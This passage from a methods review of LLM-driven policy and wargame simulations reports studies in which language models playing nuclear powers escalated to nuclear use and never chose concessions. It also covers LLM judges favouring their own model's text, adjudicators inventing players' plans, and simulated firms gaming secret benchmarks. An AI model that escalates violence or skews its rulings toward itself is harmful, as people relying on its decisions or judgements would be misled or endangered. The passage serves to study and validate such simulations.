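Still, which benchmarks widen depends on the secret weights, which the designers wrote by hand, and on the set of benchmarks. When the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal benchmarks never widened in the rule-based runs. If only the customers who care most about safety are counted, four of the 13 benchmarks switch between widening and not widening. The finding is best read as a reason to check whether the secret half of a benchmark tests the same mix of skills as the public half. Someone could check that on a real benchmark without relying on the simulated companies.

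The rule-based double agreed with the LLM-driven version on the direction of 12 of the 13 changes, although its planners had no information about which benchmarks were secret. Strategic reasoning by language models is therefore unlikely to have caused these changes, but both versions use the same scoring code and could share its faults. In a smaller comparison, where the benchmark organisation sold extra submissions to the companies it tested, the effect on market concentration had opposite signs in the two versions. Such a disagreement is useful because it identifies a result that depends on who makes the decisions, and that therefore needs evidence about how real companies make them.

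### What the market's validation protocol covers

The protocol in Appendix E of the paper follows Sargent's four checks. For data validity, Dave and colleagues give a source or a reason for every parameter. The three-month delay before secret scores appear is calibrated to how often leading laboratories improve their best results. They set the companies' starting abilities by hand, guided by 2023 benchmark results, and simply assigned each benchmark's weights. The labels are not always consistent. The appendix lists the base rate of accidents among five parameters that rest on external data, but the table of assumptions rates it as stipulated.

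They also argue that uncertainty in minor parameters doesn't affect their comparisons, because they hold those parameters constant. This argument works only if the parameters don't interact with the change under study, and they found such an interaction in their own test with a different opening set of benchmarks.

To check the conceptual model, the researchers compared the actors' incentives with documented ones, but they did not ask practitioners whether they recognised themselves in it. They also sorted the patterns the simulation reproduces by whether they were built into the design. Other designers could usefully copy this, because reproducing a pattern is much weaker evidence when the model was built to produce it. Three of the patterns, such as a lasting loss of customers after a critical accident, appear because the architecture permits them. Two follow from no single rule: one company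 tends to dominate the market, and early accidents can change how large it becomes. Across 50 LLM-driven runs, the same company finished with between 7% and 81% of the market.

For verification, the program stores the true abilities and benchmark weights where they cannot appear in any prompt. For operational validation, Dave and colleagues use the rule-based double, a few runs with other companies' language models and the test with unchanged weights. They also audit for problems specific to LLM agents, such as prompts that give away the hypothesis. For example, no prompt contains the word "gaming".

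The audit also shows that the companies' prompts have no section on the regulator's actions, so an agent learns of an intervention mainly through its effects. This limits what the simulation can be used to study. If investigating one company did not deter the others, the reason might be that their agents had no clear information about the investigation.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have argued most openly about built-in conclusions in simulations of nuclear war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations over 14 days, with one language model playing all eight in each run. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times in each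 of three scenarios.

They scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation's daily score is the sum of its actions' scores. One nuclear strike therefore cancels out thirty acts of de-escalation, the most a nation could carry out in ten days. The table gives the results for the scenario with no initial attack.

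| Model | Average score | Violent actions, % of all | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons 17 times as often as GPT-3.5. Its average score is still lower, because the score adds up actions and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score, although it was more violent than Claude 2.0 and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Ranking the models by average score alone would therefore be wrong for most purposes. Rivera and colleagues also report the counts and repeat the scoring with two other sets of weights.

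The researchers describe the scenario as neutral, but the nations' profiles are far from peaceful. One nation wants to regain its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions" and has the maximum ratings for aggression and willingness to use force. When the researchers removed the nations' goals and kept their history, the average score didn't change significantly in any of the three models they tested, though GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. They acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals.

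In 2026, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* reported much more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and no model chose any of the eight options involving a concession.

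The 95% is less informative than it sounds. Six of the 30 options count as tactical use or higher, and two of these are described as threats rather than strikes. If two players chose at random, at least one would reach that level within five turns in 89% of games, and within eleven turns, the average length of a game with a deadline, in 99%. A baseline of random players would have shown this and is very easy to run. The absence of concessions is much more striking, since random players would choose a concession 27% of the time and the models chose none in about 650 choices.

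The game's rules gave the models little reason to concede. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, so conceding loses more ground than standing still. A side wins outright by gaining enough territory, and no rule ends the game with a negotiated settlement. Strategic nuclear threats have their full effect on territory only once one side has crossed the tactical threshold, which makes crossing it more attractive. The models were given descriptions of the actions, not their numerical values, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

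The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders read that the enemy may be about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In addition, an accident rule can raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. The rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars by raising less extreme actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

The rules don't fully explain how the models behaved. The three models played very differently under the same rules, and Payne had each play both nations to check that the roles weren't causing the differences. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

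### A known ending and a third player

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, because it became far more willing to escalate. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the two in which a leader's nation or regime faces destruction. The deadline and the stakes changed together, so the games can't show which mattered.

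*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) separated them in a much simpler game. Two agents choose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The outcomes rank as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection and doing nothing as cooperation. Games could last at most ten periods, but most agents were told only that the number was unknown. Four models played 20 games in each of four versions.

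| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

Telling the agents the number of periods led to war in every game, even with Anthropic's Sonnet, which had never gone to war in the first version. The reasoning for attacking is called backward induction. Neither side can retaliate after the tenth and last period, so both should attack in it. Peace in the ninth period then earns no goodwill for the tenth, so both should attack in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. War broke out in the first period in 60 of the 80 games.

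A designer who tells agents that a race lasts three years may cause the same thing by accident. Companies rarely know when competition will end, so leaving the final turn out of the prompt, as Dave and colleagues did, is usually safer, as is testing whether mentioning it changes the result.

Adding a third agent creates more chances for someone to attack, even if each agent is as peaceful as before. If every agent attacked independently at its model's original rate, the share of games ending in war would rise from 65% to about 71%, which accounts for roughly six points of the sixteen-point increase. The agents also became more aggressive, as about 62% of them attacked, compared with 49% in the two-player version. Any simulation that compares markets with different numbers of companies should likewise correct for the number of companies before attributing the extra accidents to competition.

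Chupilkin presents the results as a way to probe theories and doesn't apply them to real states. The results are also specific to one prompt and one ranking of outcomes. Attacking is always the better choice in a single period of such a game, so the payoffs explain much of the high rate of war in the first version.

### Training data or game design

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and expected nuclear war. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

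In response to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, they suggest that escalation comes from the objectives of the game, not from the models. Panda and Reddie blame the training text, which they think contains a lot about deterrence and coercion but little about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues had already proposed a similar explanation as a hypothesis for future experiments, since scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

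Neither explanation has enough evidence behind it. League and Dawson played only a few games of each version and say that these can't distinguish the two. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players had no set goals and could write any move they liked. The evidence for training is that models behave very differently under the same rules, as GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base did. Those two differ mainly in their later training, so the comparison shows that training matters but not that military literature is to blame.

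Both explanations can also be true. An instruction to settle a dispute on one's own terms doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and a model may draw on its training to decide what the instruction permits.

A crossed experiment, which tries every combination of the suspected causes, could separate them. Researchers can't change what GPT-5.2 has read, but they can take a model whose parameters are public and train one copy further on accounts of crises that ended peacefully. Another copy would get the same amount of unrelated text, so that further training alone can't explain a difference. Both copies would then play with and without Red's objective. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of escalation:

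| Explanation | Unrelated text, no objective | Unrelated text, objective | Peaceful text, no objective | Peaceful text, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text alone | High | High | Low | Low |
| Objective alone | Low | High | Low | High |
| Both needed | Low | High | Low | Low |

The researchers should also vary whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, which gives eight combinations. With 50 runs of each, they would compare 200 runs with an objective against 200 without, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the difference. The margin would be about 20 points for comparing the objective's effect between the two copies, so detecting a modest difference in effect would take several times as many runs. Whoever classifies the free-form moves shouldn't know which version each move came from.

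When League and Dawson gave Red a fixed aim, they also made it coercive, because Red's objective required Blue to give way. Another version that told Red to end the crisis without further violence would show whether a fixed aim makes a model more aggressive even when the aim isn't coercive.

The same design would suit the four-company race. Its designers could vary the companies' objectives, offer a binding agreement in half of the runs, and rotate the language models among the companies. If the companies still raced under every objective and with every model, even when an agreement was available, the scoring weights and the short menu of actions would no longer be the obvious explanation.

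## How the adjudicator affects results

League and Dawson let their players write any move they liked, which avoids biasing them with a list of options but leaves more to the adjudicator. Suppose a simulated regulator orders an AI company to give outside investigators the activity logs of one of its systems within a week. The adjudicator decides whether the company complies, stalls or goes to court, and how much the other players hear about it. When a language model is the adjudicator, the program adds its answer to every player's next prompt as a fact about the simulated world.

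In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2011) calls adjudicators "dominant players". In a game about a tank battle, physics and the records of past battles limit what adjudicators can plausibly decide. No such records exist for his example, an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, or for a race between several builders of very powerful AI. In these games, the adjudicators decide what could happen, what did happen and what to tell each player, although they know no more about the subject than the players do. He asks why, if the adjudicators have better experts to advise them, those experts are not playing. He also warns that experienced people tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and he wants analysts to study the adjudicators' decisions as closely as the players'.

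### One order under four methods

The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (2013) distinguishes three methods of adjudication. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result, as in chess. Under free adjudication, the adjudicator relies on professional judgement, like a judge at an art show. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator may change. A panel, in which several adjudicators rule separately and someone combines their rulings, can use any of these methods.

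Epstein built a version of each for his exercise on the Hugging Face break-in. His rulebook converts a player's stated odds into the target number for the twenty-sided die:

target = (100 − stated odds in per cent) ÷ 5 + 1

The rulebook's next step is to subtract the number of arguments against the action from the number for it and add the difference to the roll, up to three points either way. The action succeeds if the total reaches the target.

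Say the regulator gives its order a 60% chance, so the target is 9. It offers three arguments (the law allows the order, the company has promised to cooperate, and the public is angry), and there is one against (the logs contain customers' data). The regulator therefore adds 2 to its roll and needs at least a 7, which gives it a 70% chance. These are invented rulings on that order:

| Method | Ruling | Chance of success | Result if the die shows 8 |
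|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Target 9, add 2 | 70% | Success |
| Semi-rigid | The judge thinks public anger adds little to the company's promise, and adds only 1 | 65% | Success |
| Free | The judge expects the company's lawyers to delay the order, and sets a target of 12 | 45% | Failure |
| Panel | Four free judges give odds of 45, 55, 65 and 75%, and the median counts | 60% | Failure |

All four rulings are defensible. The investigators start next month with the logs under the first two rulings and with nothing under the other two. If they have nothing, a paper on the simulation might conclude that regulators need stronger powers.

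Rigid rules still depend on judgement, which the designers exercise before the game starts, as Dave and colleagues did when they wrote their accident formula. Epstein's rulebook also depends on the player's own claim about the chance of success, whereas wargamers' tables normally come from independent data. A regulator that claimed a 90% chance for the same order would succeed on any roll except a 1.

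### Ruling twice on the same dice

In Epstein's exercise, seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, play six one-month turns. He took nine games with scripted moves, containing 378 actions in total, and had different adjudicators rule on the same actions and die rolls again. An outcome counts as changed if the same action on the same roll succeeds under one ruling and fails under another. The scripted players can't react to a ruling, so any change comes from the adjudicator.

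Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as judges. Epstein reran each judge on the same actions to measure how often its judgments changed.

| Share of outcomes that changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Change to expect if the two models ruled alike | 4.4% | 14.7% |

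Free judges can be expected to vary more because they have no number to start from. In the experiment, about one outcome in seven changed when a free judge ruled again.

The last row is needed to interpret the one above it. Two models with the same tendencies would still disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself, so only the excess can be due to the change of model. That excess is about 3 percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to confirm it. When Epstein recalculated the ranges by leaving out one game at a time, both ranges included zero. A researcher who replaced the judge once under free judgement and saw 17.5% of outcomes change would probably attribute the changes to the new model, although rerunning the old one would have changed nearly as many.

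The panel consisted of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. It changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successes therefore rose only from 271 to 279, and the success rates, 72% and 74%, are almost the same. But the simulated year takes a very different course if the regulator's order is among the 16 new failures and a company's attempt to hide evidence is among the 24 new successes.

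These results don't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human adjudicators ruled on the same actions. The players' estimates of their own chance of success averaged 58.5%, compared with 74.3% under the rulebook and 75.4% from the panel, and nobody knows whether the players were too modest or the adjudicators too lenient. Epstein says he measured how much rulings vary, not how good they are. He also founded The Long Game Project, the consultancy that made the exercise, which could profit if more people adopted these methods. The evidence comes from one scenario, and he did not record the exact model versions or settings.

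Semi-rigid judges may be steadier but also easier for an overconfident player to influence. Their targets closely followed the players' stated odds (the correlation was −0.93 for Gemini, where −1 would mean that the judge simply converted the claim), while the panel's targets hardly followed them (+0.09). Giving the judge a better starting number than the player's claim would help. For example, a designer could look up how often regulators in other industries obtain documents on time and let the judge adjust that figure.

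### How many rulings a conclusion needs

Epstein checked which of his exercise's four published findings held when the adjudicator changed. One was that the players adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run, and a rerun changed it in only one game. Another was that the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. The count changed every time he reran a judge, rising once and falling three times. The first finding rests on 190 rulings and the second on 15.

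Suppose a conclusion holds only if just 15 rulings all stay the same, and each has an independent 15% chance of changing when someone reruns the judge. The chance that none of them changes is 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. With a fairly consistent judge, whose rulings each have a 5% chance of changing, it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the conclusion would still fail in more than half of reruns.

Real rulings are not independent. Epstein's judges saw their own earlier rulings in the same game, and the same actions recurred from game to game, so a judge that rules differently on one argument may change several rulings together. If all 15 rulings always changed together, they would all stay the same 85% of the time, instead of 9% if they were independent, but they would all change the other 15% of the time. The true chance that all 15 stay the same is probably between 9% and 85%.

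A conclusion may also hold even if some rulings change. The condition on future agents depends on a resource reaching a threshold. Many actions contribute to that resource, so gains and losses can cancel. If the finding needed all 190 rulings to stand, it would be far more fragile than one that needed 15. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind each conclusion, which is easy to do from the logs. A researcher should also check whether the conclusion depends on a total or on a sequence in which every ruling must stand.

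In a live simulation, a failed order would change what the regulator tries the next month. The script in this experiment was fixed throughout, so the experiment can't show whether such effects grow or fade.

### Asking the same judge again

The simplest remedy is to have the judge rule several times and take the majority ruling. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this on comparisons between pairs of answers. On average, it took 11 rulings for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 rulings. Repeating rulings this often takes a lot of compute if done for every action in a large simulation, but it is practical for the few actions on which a conclusion depends.

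In a game with dice, the researcher can ask the judge for the odds several times, take the median and roll once. This removes much of the variation in the judge's estimates and keeps the uncertainty that the die is supposed to represent. A judge that writes what happens next, like the one in Hogan and Brennen's Snow Globe, mixes these two sources of variation. If an order fails in three runs out of ten, the researcher can't tell whether the result reflects the judge's estimate that such orders fail 30% of the time or its inconsistency in judging this one.

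Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts, with a reliability of 0.979 out of 1. But swapping the order of the two answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts, compared with about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the repeats should therefore be run with an irrelevant detail changed, such as which company's plan comes first.

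### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel should do better than one judge if its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula that corrects for similar months within a run also works for judges with similar errors, and it shows that these nine are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges.

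Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost always have been right. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

Stronger models' errors can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to 400 prompts. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong on the same prompt 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

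If the correlation between the errors of Epstein's four judges fell between these two results, the panel would be equivalent to roughly 1.5 to 1.8 independent judges. This is only an illustration, because both studies used questions with reference answers. Rulings on an imaginary regulator's order have no such answers, so nobody can count the judges' errors or know how much they overlap.

It is also unclear how much it helps to use judges from several developers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel outperformed each individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation among Google's own models (0.40) as among leading models from different companies (0.42), though leading models shared few errors with small, openly available ones. But independent judges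 are useful only if they are also accurate enough. A mixed panel of 11 provided as much information as 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right slightly less often (91.5%) than that of the three leading models (93.3%).

Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence of accuracy, especially when they were probably trained on the same commentary. If every judge has absorbed the view that transparency rules work, a policymaker can learn little from a unanimous ruling that one succeeded. Epstein describes a case in which eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question about Australian clinical policy, and an AI auditor then sided with them against the official source.

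Disagreement was not informative either, at least in his panel. He had expected the panel to change the rulebook's outcome more often when its members' odds were far apart, but it did so in 10.5% of those cases and 9.1% of the cases where the odds were close. The odds also have to include the points that each judge allowed, because the targets alone can exaggerate a dispute. In one case, four judges set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12, but with those points added, the chances of success were 50, 65, 65 and 75%.

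### One model in every role

In Snow Globe, the language model that adjudicates can also invent the scenario, identify the key players and answer questions about the game afterwards. If the same model also plays the companies, no step independently checks another. For example, if the model's outputs reflect an assumption that voluntary safety pledges work, the company agent may propose a pledge, the adjudicator may rule that rivals honour it, and the summary may report that pledges were effective. These outputs appear to support one another, but they all come from the same assumption.

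A judge may also favour moves written in its own style. Epstein cites research in which models preferred their own text, and those better at recognising it had a stronger preference. He avoided the problem by scripting the players. The three-model juries in the four-company race ruled on live players, so their designers would need to test for this bias.

A researcher can test the adjudicator's effect by saving the players' moves, replacing only the adjudicator and comparing the rulings, as Epstein did. If Claude's moves succeed more often when Claude adjudicates than when Gemini does, and Gemini's moves succeed more often when Gemini adjudicates, the adjudicators are probably favouring their own model family. For the summary, a program can count outcomes directly from the log. Where the summary needs judgement, someone who has not seen the model's version can write a second one from the same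 log.

The adjudicator may also change the players' moves. Hogan and Brennen report that poor rulings often departed from the players' stated plans, usually because the model had invented new plans. Downes-Martin's method for human games would catch this, because analysts compare the message each player meant to send with the one the other side received. The designers of a 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College collected their data that way. In an LLM simulation, analysts would compare each agent's plan with the adjudicator's account of it.

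### Records, abstention and audits

Logging a reason for each ruling lets readers compare the adjudicator's rulings. If it rejects one company's appeal because courts are slow and accepts another's a month later because courts are quick, a reader can find the contradiction. But the logged reason is more text from the same model, so it doesn't prove why the model ruled as it did.

Another remedy is to let judges abstain. In some wargames, players vote on whether an action succeeds and may answer "not sure", and the organisers treat the number of such votes as a sign of how contentious the question is. Epstein gave his panel members this option, but they never used it in 1,511 rulings. Abstaining required confidence below 0.4, and the lowest that any of them reported was 0.56. Forcing models to consider abstaining might produce useful doubt or mere compliance, and he has not tested which. Until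 someone does, researchers can identify the pivotal rulings themselves and continue the simulation from both outcomes, to check whether the conclusion depends on, for example, whether the investigators get the logs.

Human audits are the main way to find out whether rulings are reasonable. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 actions without seeing the models' decisions. If they disagreed with a fifth of the rulings, a sample of that size would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The auditors should also rule separately, so that their agreement with each other can serve as the baseline. Such an audit works well for catching rulings made by ignoring an established fact or misreading a law. It works less well on questions without precedent, where Downes-Martin's warning about overconfident experts applies to the auditors too.

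Whoever chooses the adjudicator may want a particular result. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson et al., 2017) collects the views of 17 practitioners who met under the Military Operations Research Society. They were most concerned about a game that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". They listed tricks for building one, such as putting supporters of an idea on the adjudication team, steering rulings towards preselected outcomes, and adjudicating with simulations that nobody can inspect. Their remedies include independent reviewers and monitors, and a rule that the sponsor must not adjudicate.

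These are professional opinions, not experimental results, but they apply easily to language-model adjudicators. An AI company that sponsors a simulation of licensing rules should not write the adjudicator's prompt, and its own model should not be the only judge. A language model is hard to inspect, and someone can rewrite its prompt until the rulings look right without the final transcript showing it. The team should finalise the prompt before the main runs and keep every earlier version. Downes-Martin and colleagues also criticise relying on a single method of adjudication, so repeating the most important rulings under a second method would be sensible.

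Epstein proposes that researchers publish an adjudication statement with eight items:

1. the method, how far the judge may depart from the rules, and whether it may abstain
2. the exact model, its settings and the software that calls it
3. the full instructions, and the order in which the judge saw the cases
4. how often different judges agree
5. how much of the final score depends on the judge
6. the size and result of any human audit
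7. the number of rulings behind each main conclusion
8. how often the same judge changes its rulings when it repeats them

Most of this is already in the records, so it takes no extra experiments. The eighth item needs a second run, which is worth doing on Epstein's evidence, because without it readers wouldn't know whether 3% or 16% of the outcomes would change. The statement doesn't show whether the rulings were right. Epstein's own version lacks the model versions and settings, and its entry for the human audit is "none", which shows how easily a team can lose the necessary information.

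## Checking results against real events and human-played games

An adjudicator can rule consistently and still be wrong, so researchers have to compare the simulation's results with evidence from outside it. For AI governance, that means real events or games that people have played.

### Patterns, past cases and predictions

The easiest test is to compare a simulation's results with a broad pattern, such as a few AI companies dominating a market. It is also the weakest, because many different simulations would produce the same pattern (equifinality). A more demanding test is to have the agents replay a past case with only the information that the real actors had. The hardest is to predict an event that has not happened yet, since neither the designer nor the language model can know the answer.

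*From Script to Stage* (2025) simulates the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and measures how closely the text of the agents' decisions resembles the historical record. The researchers then made the simulated Kennedy a consistent hardliner, and the crisis ended in limited fighting. The historical comparison does little to support that result, because any large language model has been trained on many accounts of the crisis. Its agents could reproduce the real events from their training data, but they have no such accounts to follow when Kennedy behaves differently.

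### When the model has read the ending

A backtest checks a model against past events. This works for a traditional model whose data stop before those events, but a language model's training text often continues for years after them. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time up to 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. They also prove that once a model has seen the outcomes, no one can tell from its answers whether it is predicting them or remembering them.

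*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The models did better on questions settled before their training data ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of this advantage overall, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, the category closest to AI governance. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading the transcripts would not have exposed the problem.

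Some of the remaining advantage may be legitimate. A model has more background information about the months just before its training ended, which helps it forecast even when the answer was not in its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended. Four of them still did significantly better on the older of these questions, a difference the usual check would have counted as leakage. The gap that Li, Wang and colleagues measured therefore shows that the instruction fails to make past and future questions comparable, but probably overstates how much the models had memorized.

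Zhang and Stadie also planted leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents and removed the outcomes from one copy's set. A single document that stated the outcome improved the other copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Their formula explains why a faint memory is enough to distort a test:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

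Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a law a 30% chance of passing, and the law passed. Its Brier score would be 0.7², or 0.49. If the model half remembers the outcome (w = 0.5), its forecast rises to 65% and its score falls by three quarters, to 0.35², or about 0.12.

In the planted test, leakage helped about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest. This makes famous surprises a poor way to validate a simulation, because the cases that would impress a policymaker most are also the ones where remembering the outcome helps most. But among current models, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5, though their tests could have missed smaller effects in the others.

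Leakage can also enter through the people who prepare the test. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) simulated a company that reinvents itself in nine technological eras from 1990 to 2040. Even if every fact in a briefing predates the era, whoever picks the facts knows which ones turned out to matter. Mentioning one rival's unreleased chatbot in a briefing for a simulated AI company in the autumn of 2022 would reveal that the chatbot was going to be important. The company's scores rose from era to era in all four runs, but the judge's ratings for avoiding hindsight fell at the same time, so the rise may partly reflect hindsight rather than learning. The judge was also the same model as the players.

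Searching the web with a date limit has a similar weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

### Cut-offs, altered names and unpublished cases

The cleanest remedy is to use a model whose training data contains nothing about the outcome. Some researchers train such models from scratch. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one with about 7 billion parameters and no training text from after 1913, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930. These models could be useful for simulating the diplomacy of their period, but not for simulating AI policy, which their training data doesn't cover.

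For recent events, a researcher can use an ordinary model whose training ended before the event. Such a model is usually weaker than current ones, though not always at the task being tested. Le and colleagues had three models judge whether AI policies from 2024 onwards would help or harm 34 kinds of organisation. The best score came from GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021. However, a successful test with an old model validates the simulation only when it runs on that model.

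Altering names takes less work, but the evidence on whether it prevents recognition is mixed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' calls with investors, with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. By contrast, *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI stock traders, replaced company names and dates in market data, and attempts to recover both succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Price series evidently have fewer recognisable features than transcripts. AI policy cases are closer to transcripts, because a description such as "a union of 27 countries delays its rules for high-risk AI" identifies the case without names.

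Removing more detail makes a case harder to recognise but also harder to judge. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 layoffs, which may be a sign of collapse at a struggling retailer but of discipline at a profitable technology company. Without the name and the number, the two announcements read the same. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini predict credit downgrades from transcripts of calls held after its training data ended, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. It still predicted better from the original transcripts than from the masked ones. When a simulation fails on a disguised case, the missing detail may therefore be the cause.

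Unpublished cases avoid both problems. For example, an agency could compare simulated decisions with the real ones in its own closed files. The student games that Solopova and colleagues used come close to this, because a model is unlikely to have read what a classroom decided, although they record moves in a game and not real policy. Once a paper describes an unpublished case, later models may be trained on it, which would make the case less useful for validation.

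For a claim about real policy, closed files seem the best of these remedies, but few researchers can get them. Other researchers can wait for new events and check their simulations against those.

### Recording forecasts in advance

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids leakage by recording models' estimates of economic figures before the official release. A team could test an AI governance simulation in the same way:

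1. Save the exact model (ideally one that the team can download), prompts, rules and adjudicator, and change nothing afterwards.
2. Write questions with a deadline and a named source that will settle them, such as an official journal.
3. Run the simulation many times and record the share of runs in which each event happens. If a law passes in 70 runs out of 100, the forecast is 70%.
4. On the same day, record the forecasts of some simple baselines and of human forecasters who have the same information.
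5. Deposit everything with a third party, and score every question when its deadline passes.

The EU's delay of its AI rules would have made a good question. Many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. On 1 January 2026, a team could have asked whether a postponement would be in force before 2 August. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

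All the forecasts and the three national bills in the following example are invented. The baseline forecast for every proposal is a 25% chance of passing on time, the rate for similar proposals in the past.

| Event | Happened? | Simulation | Baseline | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU postponement | Yes | 70% | 25% | 90% |
| Bill A | No | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Bill B | No | 30% | 25% | 20% |
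| Bill C | No | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| **Average Brier score** | | **0.095** | **0.188** | **0.018** |

For the EU question, the simulation scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. For Bill A it scores 0.4², or 0.16. Its average is about half the baseline's, but the whole advantage comes from the EU question. On the three bills alone, the simulation does worse, scoring 0.097 against the baseline's 0.063. The human forecasters beat both. Four questions are far too few to judge by, and several questions about the same EU amendment would count as little more than one.

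The date of the forecast also matters. A team that gave the postponement a 95% chance in the last week of July would deserve little credit. If a simulation's designers had given the EU no option to change its own timetable, the simulation would have put the chance of postponement at zero and received the worst possible score of 1.

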